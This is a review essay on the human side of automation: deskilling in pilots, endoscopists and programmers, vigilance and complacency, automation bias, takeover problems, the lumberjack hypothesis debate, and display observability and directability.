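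Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or else by practising on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so operators also need to learn general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

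Finally, Bainbridge proposed that computers support human decisions by giving advice, catching errors or taking over some tasks when the operator is busy. She was cautious about this too. In one study, computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well 16 airline pilots had kept their flying skills. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. Each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, beside a copilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

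Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills "mostly intact" but a little rusty, even though only two of them ever practised with all the main aids switched off. During arrivals, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 2% of the time with the autopilot and 10% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble controlling speed after breaking off a landing. With 16 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

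The thinking that goes with manual flying was much weaker. In one test the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route. Nearly all of them could still operate the beacon equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next:

| Navigation error | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Failed to set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
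| Misjudged the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Descended below the permitted minimum | 3 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without a significant error. The errors were not all independent, since the four pilots who set the wrong course also missed the point for breaking off.

Casner and colleagues then disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off four times or more. The pilots usually noticed that something was wrong, but often failed to cross-check other instruments or act in time.

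About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. But some pilots may be less attentive in general, which would lead to both more wandering thoughts and more errors.

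The study's main weakness is that it did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. It shows which skills were weak, but their decline is inferred from the pilots' original training. The results support Bainbridge's claims about knowledge and diagnosis more than those about manual skill. However, the pilots had been thoroughly trained to fly by hand, and Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if future pilots get less of that training.

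### Polyp detection before and after AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

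The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

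Even if the AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI's help, which is a problem of attention. They also defend their short study period by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much within a few months. That argument also makes a real loss of skill less likely.

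A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
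| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after the AI was gone differed significantly from its rate before. The odds ratio for the experienced group was 0.93, where 1 means no change, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted ratio was 0.69.

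In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to AI may relax on days without it, but recover once it is gone for good. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, the Norwegian study was a prospective trial over a much longer period, and it makes a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seem less likely.

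### Learning to program with AI

Beginners may never acquire the skills that experienced pilots and doctors may lose. The most relevant evidence on programmers is a 2026 randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar code library with or without AI help.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who did not, and they did not finish the task significantly faster. The difference in scores was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an educational experiment. Screen recordings showed that AI users who stayed engaged with the problem tended to preserve their learning, while those who delegated it to the AI tended to learn less. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have differed from the others from the start.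 The sample was also small, and a quiz about one library is weak evidence of how years of working with AI affect a programmer's skill.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those with AI scored 0.89 on the coding tasks, against 0.69 for those without, but did worse on later tests of what they remembered. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI accurately recalled a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. An employer who looked only at the finished programs would have wrongly ranked the AI group higher for unaided work.

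AI does not always have this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a supervised experiment with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains came mostly from people who used it to explain concepts. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed engineering material. AI with a structured way of asking questions raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect.

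These results fit Bainbridge's claim that people build knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. They also suggest that automation need not prevent this learning if the learner still does the thinking.

### Why the ironies persist

Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, concluded in 2017 that the ironies remained unresolved. His main reason is that nobody can guarantee a complex system will never behave unexpectedly. Regulators, companies and the public will therefore keep demanding human operators, who will keep facing the problems Bainbridge described.

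He adds some practical reasons. Designers keep adding functions, often more than operators need or can master in the training available. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so companies have little incentive to provide more than regulators require. One of Bainbridge's main remedies was occasional manual flying, but one airline discouraged its pilots from doing it. In 2013 one of its crews did not notice that the automation had stopped controlling their speed, and their Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco.

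Automation can also hide a lack of skill that was there all along, an irony that Strauch identifies but Bainbridge did not. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two flight examinations before passing each on the second attempt. A colleague said the captain usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control speed, however, and when the captain had to manage speed in cloud and snow, he let the aircraft become too slow to fly.

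These cases show that the ironies still matter, but because Strauch selected them for that purpose, they cannot show how often automation causes or prevents such accidents.

### Human variability

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the criticism from automation to the human-factors profession itself. They argue that the profession has treated people as unreliable machine parts since its early days. It sees the variability of human performance as a defect and tries to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet those remedies work only because people vary what they do when the remedies fall short.

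Procedures are the clearest example. The people who write them imagine how the work will go, but real conditions always differ somewhat, so workers have to adapt. Breaking a rule is sometimes safer than following it, because the rule's author didn't foresee the situation. Designers face the same limits. When one hospital introduced new monitoring equipment for heart operations, staff had to go through an elaborate set-up before each operation to get a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen.

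One argument about automation starts from the finite automaton, a formal model of a machine with a fixed set of inputs, outputs and internal states. Fixed rules determine its next state and output from its present state and input. The machine works properly only if its user supplies an input that the designers anticipated, so the designers have to treat the user as another finite automaton. This assumption is unreliable because people interpret information in far more ways than any designer can list.

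Hollnagel and Dekker are right that supervisors need room to improvise, since Bainbridge's operators are there to handle cases nobody planned for. But variability also includes the novice's overcorrections and the doctor's lapses of attention. They accept that variability has to stay "within acceptable limits" but give no method for setting them. A useful rule would have to separate variation that responds to the situation from variation that does not. Practice can make routine actions more consistent and give people more options in an emergency.

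### A cost worth paying?

Automation may still have made the world much safer, even if it weakens people's skills. Strauch reports that accidents involving airliners, refineries and nuclear power stations had become less frequent. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge wrote, but when Strauch wrote in 2017, the country had not had a fatal commercial jet crash since 2013.

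Automation deserves only part of the credit. Strauch also credits more reliable hardware, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training. Some of the most valuable devices, such as those that warn of high ground or approaching aircraft, inform pilots without taking over the flying, so they can save lives with much less risk to manual skill.

The objection is still a good one, because automation can improve safety even as crews lose skill. Suppose automation cuts the emergencies that need a human rescue from 100 to 10 per million flights, but crews, for lack of practice, now fail in 5% of them instead of 1%. Expected losses fall from 1 to 0.5 per million flights, so the automation is worth having. The crews' skills are still worth maintaining, because if practice brought the failure rate back down to 1%, losses would fall to 0.1.

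The balance also depends on how often people have to work without help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 points whenever the AI was off, a hospital would still find adenomas in more patients if it used the AI in at least 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI had already lowered the unaided rates in such trials. If it had lowered them by the full 6.0 points, the true gain would be only 2.1 points, and the hospital would have to use the AI in about 74% of examinations. These are rough figures from different settings, and if the Norwegian result is typical, there may be no lasting loss to offset.

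Evidence from aviation also may not apply to other work. Commercial pilots typically learn on simple aircraft without automation, as Strauch notes, so they start with the skills that automation may later weaken. A programmer who has used AI since the first lesson may never have learned to program without it.

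## How well people monitor automation and take over from it

Supervisors who have kept their skills can still miss the moment when the automation needs them, or take over without knowing what state it has left things in. Researchers attribute such failures to four effects that people often confuse. Each can affect someone supervising a car that steers and brakes for itself:

| Effect | What goes wrong | Example |
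|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch | After 40 minutes, the driver misses a hazard they would have caught at the start |
| Complacency | People check the automation too rarely because it usually works | The driver reads messages and hardly looks at the road |
| Automation bias | People follow a machine's cue, or its silence, against other evidence | The driver sees brake lights ahead but does nothing because the car gives no warning |
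| Out-of-the-loop problem | People who take over do not understand the situation well enough to act | The driver grabs the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane |

The remedies differ too. A rest break may restore a driver's vigilance, but it will not tell them what is in the next lane.

### Falling vigilance

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators watched for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, but they missed more signals as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare but important events.

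Mackworth's clock test imitated the monotony of watching a radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and participants had to report the jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

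*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews published by the US National Academies, reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour period. Many later experiments showed the same pattern, with most of the loss occurring in the first 20 to 35 minutes.

The half-hour break restored performance completely. In one version of the test, performance also rose sharply when participants received a telephone call they had been waiting for, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. The interruption probably mattered more than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth found no benefit from simply urging people to be especially attentive. Telling participants to be on high alert because an aircraft was entering a danger zone did not help either. Employers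 should therefore expect more from breaks than from reminders to concentrate.

A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean that people see less well. They may have become more reluctant to report a signal when they are unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, as:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

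The hit rate is the share of real signals that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that they report. The function z converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). Suppose someone monitoring a system at first reports 85% of signals and 5% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. An hour later they report only 73% of signals and 2% of non-signals. Their d′ is still about 2.7, so they can tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but they now need more evidence before reporting one.

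Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which explanation is right. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more cautious without losing sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

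A watcher may also stop paying attention for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that the watcher will then report fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms, which can look like caution. Across the recent experiments reviewed in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), caution and lapses of attention predicted the decline more consistently than loss of sensitivity did.

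Some of this caution may be reasonable, because a person who learns that signals are rare should want stronger evidence before reporting one. But it can be dangerous when a missed signal matters much more than a false alarm. Training may help to correct it, since people who first practise with frequent signals tend to detect more later, even when signals are rare.

Results from the clock test do not transfer directly to a control room. In experiments by Adams and his associates, people spent several hours monitoring complex displays with 6 to 36 signal sources. Their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed signals throughout. By contrast, people supervising a simulated automated car got worse at detecting hazards over a 40-minute drive. Vigilance can therefore fall in realistic tasks, but no half-hour limit applies to every job.

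### Complacency and competing tasks

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines a person monitoring an automated system as complacent if they check it less often than they should and perform badly as a result.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence of how such complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

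After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people using automation with changing reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing. This suggests that mental fatigue alone did not cause the missed failures. When the automation seemed predictable, people gave more of their attention to the tasks that clearly needed it.

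Checking automation less often can be sensible, although the word "complacency" makes it sound like a moral failing. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people weigh the expected value of information against the time and effort needed to get it. Suppose each check takes five seconds, 1 check in 1,000 would reveal a failure, and a missed failure wastes an hour of work. A check then saves 3.6 seconds on average, less than the time it takes. The check would still be worthwhile if a missed failure could kill someone.

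To show that somebody was complacent, an investigator should establish how often a good monitor would have checked the automation. Researchers often infer complacency from a missed or late detection instead. This is weaker evidence, because even a person who checks at the right intervals will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the automation fails.

Very reliable automation also gives people little chance to learn how it fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. A pilot who used such a system for 20,000 hours would have about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing it fail. Where failures are more common, busy operators may not keep track of them. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under heavy workload may rely on their earlier judgement of a machine instead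 of updating it, but its experiment used only one task and so did not test this.

### Automation bias

A complacent supervisor does not look for evidence that the machine is wrong, but automation bias can persist even in people who have seen that evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, therefore distinguish a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence they could easily have checked, from a strong form, in which they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway.

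A navigation app may send a driver down a closed road. A driver who never looks at the signs shows weak automation bias, while one who reads "road closed" and drives on because the app says so shows strong automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to complacency and associate it with negligence, and they see the strong form as an unjustified transfer of trust in which people give up their own judgement. A larger sign might help the first driver but not the second, who has already read it.

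In an influential early experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right, and the students could check it against their instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than those working without it. Many also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though the instruments contradicted it.

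Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine stayed silent, and an error of commission when a person takes a wrong action that the machine prompted. Neither error alone shows how strong the automation bias was, because an experimenter also has to know whether the person looked at the instruments.

People can also trust automation too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that users often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect perfection and overreact to mistakes. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical could therefore help those who trust a machine too much but lead others to reject good advice.

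### Taking over from outside the loop

After noticing a failure, people still have to take over, and Bainbridge had predicted that those who suddenly took control would lack a current picture of the process. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested a similar idea with decisions about car navigation. An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, did none, some or all of the work. It then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

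After the automation failed, people who had worked with it took longer to decide than people who had worked manually, and full automation caused the most difficulty. Endsley and Kiris also tested situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Participants with automation still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this was probably because people had changed from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

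Other researchers use "out-of-the-loop" more broadly. Angelia Sebok and Christopher Wickens include complacency, reduced engagement and loss of skill. The broader use covers more of what can go wrong in a takeover but makes causes harder to separate. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning complain that readers cannot tell whether being out of the loop causes a loss of situation awareness, results from it, or is the same thing.

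Endsley reviewed a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents and counted out-of-the-loop or awareness problems in 58%, difficulty in directing the automation in 36% and confusion about it in 27%. Some cases had more than one problem. The 58% figure shows that pilots often lacked awareness, but not how often this happened because automation had taken them out of the loop.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

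An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but even a very accurate alarm will mostly be false if faults are rare. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 has a fault, and that an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of cases without one. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
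| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, which is about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

P(fault given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The alarm is informative, since it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 9%. But an operator who responds to every alarm will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven.

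Ignoring the alarm can then take less time overall. If a full response takes 10 minutes and a missed fault causes an hour's delay, responding saves only about 5.4 minutes of delay on average, because only 9% of alarms are real. Responding saves time overall only when the delay from a missed fault is at least 11 times as long as the response. Operators should clearly respond where a missed fault could be fatal, but each response still takes time they may need for something else.

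Detecting more faults would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Even if the alarm detected every fault, only 9.1% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about half.

Another solution is to add a second check. If an independent sensor with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the probability of a fault would rise to about 91%. Operators could then check an alarm quickly before starting a costly response. But the two sensors must be independent, because a shared fault could trigger both.

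The lack of an alarm is much stronger evidence in this example. A fault is present in only 1 of about 99,000 cases without an alarm, so operators have good reason to rely on silence. The danger is that they will keep relying on it after a change, such as a broken sensor, has made it less reliable.

This arithmetic also shows why a single reliability figure can mislead. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of about 70–75% reliability, below which automation may produce worse results than no automation. The alarm in the example exceeds that threshold because it is right in 99% of cases, yet most of its alarms are false. Anyone deciding whether an alarm is useful needs to know how common faults are, as well as how often the alarm is right.

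### The lumberjack hypothesis

If people lose awareness as automation does more of the work, a more automated system could be both better in normal use and worse when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The hypothesis concerns the degree of automation, which increases when a machine takes over more of a given stage of the work, or takes over later stages such as deciding and acting. As the degree of automation rises, the hypothesis predicts that:

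- routine performance will improve;
- workload will fall;
- situation awareness will decline;
- performance after an unexpected automation failure will get worse.

The main support comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. According to Sebok and Wickens's later account, it combined 16 experiments that varied the degree of automation and measured performance in normal operation and when the automation failed. The overall trends matched all four predictions, although results varied considerably between experiments.

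The hypothesis does not imply that designers should always automate less. If p is the probability of failure, more automation is worthwhile on average when:

(1 − p) × routine gain > p × extra loss in a failure

For example, suppose a higher degree of automation saves one minute per routine task and fails once in 1,000 tasks. It saves time overall if each failure adds less than 999 minutes (nearly 17 hours). An office could accept that trade-off for a photocopier, but in a nuclear power plant, the harm from one badly handled failure could outweigh many years of saved time.

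### The nuclear simulator experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the lumberjack effect would appear among professionals doing realistic work. Most of the evidence came from novices doing simplified tasks, whereas professional operators have training, procedures and colleagues to help them. In a nuclear simulator experiment published in 2020, they tested eight professional crews with four degrees of automation.

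The stuck relief valve was part of a longer sequence of events. Each scenario had three phases:

1. The crew spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open, giving the crew a chance to notice the fault.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or an electrical failure, brought the relief system into use. The crew needed to close a separate block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
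3. The reactor shut down automatically. The relief system operated again, and the crew again had to close the block valve.

Each of the eight crews worked with all four degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the degree of automation had no significant effect on response time or task performance. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. This trend accounted for 30% of the variation in their measure of situation awareness and had a p-value of 0.01, meaning that if automation had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur in about one in 100 experiments.

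The operators themselves were less positive. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty from being out of the loop.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and his colleagues argued that eight crews were too few to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original test may have been weak and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a reported statistical power of 94%, meaning it should detect an effect of an assumed size 94% of the time. It still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

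This is a substantial reply, but it does not prove that the effect is zero. Statistical power depends on the assumed effect size, so a smaller effect could still have gone undetected. In a nuclear plant, even a small increase in failed recoveries might matter.

Endsley's objection about surprise is harder to answer. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so crews would probably expect another one after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews never found it, and response times varied. The task therefore remained difficult, but crews may still have expected the fault. This makes the experiment better evidence about how crews handle a difficult fault with automation than about how they respond when a rare one catches them unprepared.

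She also criticised the order of the conditions, because if crews improved with practice, this could hide an effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had randomised the order for each crew, which prevents a systematic bias, but with only eight crews some imbalance could remain by chance. They conceded that a more carefully balanced order would have been good practice.

The situation-awareness result is less convincing than the performance results. After each scenario, operators filled in a questionnaire rating the importance of various plant measurements, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Endsley, Wickens and Loft all doubted that this captured what operators had understood when the fault occurred, since the operators could have worked it out later. Jamieson and Skraaning said that they had wanted to avoid interrupting the simulation, and that the fault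 recurred throughout it. They had developed the questionnaire as a simpler alternative to an eye-tracking method. In two earlier studies, scores from the eye-tracking method correlated with those of an established measure, but this doesn't support the questionnaire.

One of Endsley's objections to the result was mistaken. She questioned the differences in awareness because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. But each crew worked in every condition, so the analysis could compare each crew's awareness across conditions. Differences between crews can make the intervals wide enough to overlap even when most crews show the same change.

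Even a real improvement in awareness might not refute the lumberjack hypothesis. Endsley explains that automation can free people to take in more information, but this benefit tends to disappear when other tasks compete for their attention. She thought the nuclear crews had no competing tasks, while Jamieson and Skraaning said the crews had to diagnose several problems at once. This disagreement matters because participants in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues became complacent only when they had other work to do.

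The operators' complaints also deserve some weight. Loft argues that experts know how much work they can handle, so their discomfort could be a sign of problems that an experiment with only eight crews would miss. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation. The experiment cannot settle this, but studying crews after months of practice on the same system could show whether the complaints fade.

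Wickens and his colleagues also pointed out that the study did not compare routine operation with abnormal conditions. It could therefore show whether more automation made recovery worse, but not whether the automation had helped crews before the fault, as the lumberjack hypothesis also predicts.

### What a null result can show

Endsley argues that the lumberjack effect is a tendency, so a single experiment that doesn't show the effect does not disprove it. She lists conditions that can make it stronger or weaker, including competing tasks, training and the information on the display. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the hypothesis predicts an effect of automation in general. They say that if it applies only in certain conditions, its supporters should say which ones and test them in realistic settings.

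Both points are reasonable, but they narrow the original hypothesis. A designer needs to know when more automation is likely to impair recovery, not just that it sometimes does. If supporters explain every negative result with a condition they name only afterwards, no experiment can count against the hypothesis.

Loft suggests analysing the results with Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it cannot measure support for the idea that there is none. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

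Bayes factor = P(data if there is no effect) ÷ P(data if there is an effect)

A Bayes factor of 12 means the results were 12 times as likely if automation had no effect as if it had one, which Loft would class as strong evidence. A value near 1 means the results barely favor either hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the value depends on subjective assumptions made beforehand. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing their assumptions before collecting data and showing how much the value changes under different ones.

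Most experiments randomise failures and show each participant several in one session. This schedule is unrealistic, and better statistics would not fix it. Loft points out that people often miss the first failure but get better at detecting later ones. A supervisor of nearly perfect automation may face only one serious failure in a career, so average performance over many failures could give too optimistic an estimate. The nuclear experiment and much of the laboratory evidence for the lumberjack effect have this weakness.

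### Novices in simple tasks and experts in realistic ones

The evidence for the lumberjack hypothesis is fairly strong for novices in simple tasks. Across the laboratory experiments, more automation tended to improve routine work and impair recovery from failures. The size of the effect varies with the task, so designers cannot use these experiments to set a standard penalty for every system.

There is much less evidence about experts doing realistic tasks. One study tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. In normal conditions, they performed better with the aid. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to perform better without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites this study as showing that an aid can make performance worse, but the result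 only suggests this.

Two other experiments, with inexperienced participants, also showed trends in the direction the lumberjack hypothesis predicts, but the trends were not statistically significant. One had six participants and the other had three in each condition. Jamieson and Skraaning had cited both, along with the study of controllers, as evidence against the hypothesis, while Endsley sees the trends as support for it. With so few participants, the two experiments are weak evidence for either side.

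Accidents show that even experienced professionals can lose awareness and fail to recover. But accident lists leave out most of the occasions when a crew recovered, so they cannot show whether recovery becomes less likely as automation increases.

In a direct test, each professional crew would face one unexpected failure after enough normal operation to get used to the automation. Suppose 80% of crews recovered with low automation and 50% with high automation. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 36 crews in each group, or 72 in total, which is nine times as many as in the nuclear experiment.

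## What supervisors need to see and to change

A well-trained and attentive supervisor can still fail if the displays do not show what the automation is doing, or if the only way to correct it is to switch it off. Airline crews faced both problems in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers took over much of the work of guiding aircraft.

### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) summarised several years of research on how airline pilots worked with this automation. They had talked to pilots and instructors, used surveys and incident reports, and watched crews in flight simulators. The pilots and instructors described the automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short".

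MCAS was strong, silent and difficult to direct. Strong automation has the authority to change something important, such as thrust or height, without a supervisor's approval. Silent automation gives its supervisors little sign of what it is doing or about to do. Automation is difficult to direct if supervisors cannot change its course of action in the time they have.

An autopilot must be strong enough to move the controls, but a machine's authority should match its ability. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes errors in both directions. Because a failure would have been so costly, NASA had a large team of engineers direct its early Mars rovers in detail, which left some of the rovers' abilities unused. The opposite error is to let a machine act freely in situations it cannot handle. Bradshaw and colleagues add that even when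 authority and ability match, people work badly with a capable machine they do not understand.

### Observability and directability

Observability is how readily a supervisor can tell what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter took these questions from pilots' descriptions of incidents, building on a list by the cockpit researcher Earl Wiener. Pilots also asked how they had got into a particular mode, and how to stop the machine from doing something.

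Woods and Sarter propose a demanding test of observability, which is whether displays help people notice things they were not looking for. A display can contain the data and still fail this test. A busy pilot, for example, may have no reason to look at a word in the corner of a screen. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

One recommendation is for displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. The moving map already did this for an aircraft's route over the ground. An equivalent for climbs and descents is harder to design, because it has to show height and time as well as position.

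Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose ice builds up on one wing, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by applying more and more correction. A human copilot would have mentioned the growing effort, but the crew sees only level flight until the autopilot reaches its limit and hands over an aircraft that immediately starts to roll.

Woods and Sarter want displays to show when automation is having difficulty or nearing the limit of its authority. A simple alarm tends to sound too early or too late, and a noise every time the trim moves would be a constant distraction. They prefer a warning that builds up in stages, but they don't specify where the stages should begin. Designers would have to find that out by testing prototypes with crews.

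Directability is how easily a supervisor can change what the automation is doing without switching it off. Many systems offer only full automation or full manual control. The supervisor must then either accept a poor solution or take over a worsening situation without the computer's help. According to Woods and Sarter, earlier work on aircraft, space operations and electronic troubleshooting showed that this arrangement works poorly.

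For example, a flight-planning program might propose a route through a storm. If the program is directable, the dispatcher can mark the area as closed and ask for another route, while the program still does the fuel calculations. Otherwise, the dispatcher has to plan the whole flight by hand.

Directability also depends on how much time there is. A command that takes six keystrokes is a small nuisance in cruise but may be impossible to enter just before landing. When something goes wrong, the crew has more to watch and discuss, so a clumsy interface takes the most effort when the crew is busiest. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing for pilots to learn was when to "click it off", meaning turn off the automation.

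### Modes and automation surprises

The same action can have different effects in different modes. For example, the keystrokes that normally enter a password correctly will enter the wrong one if caps lock is on. A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Woods and Sarter treat this as a joint breakdown, because it takes both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input in different ways.

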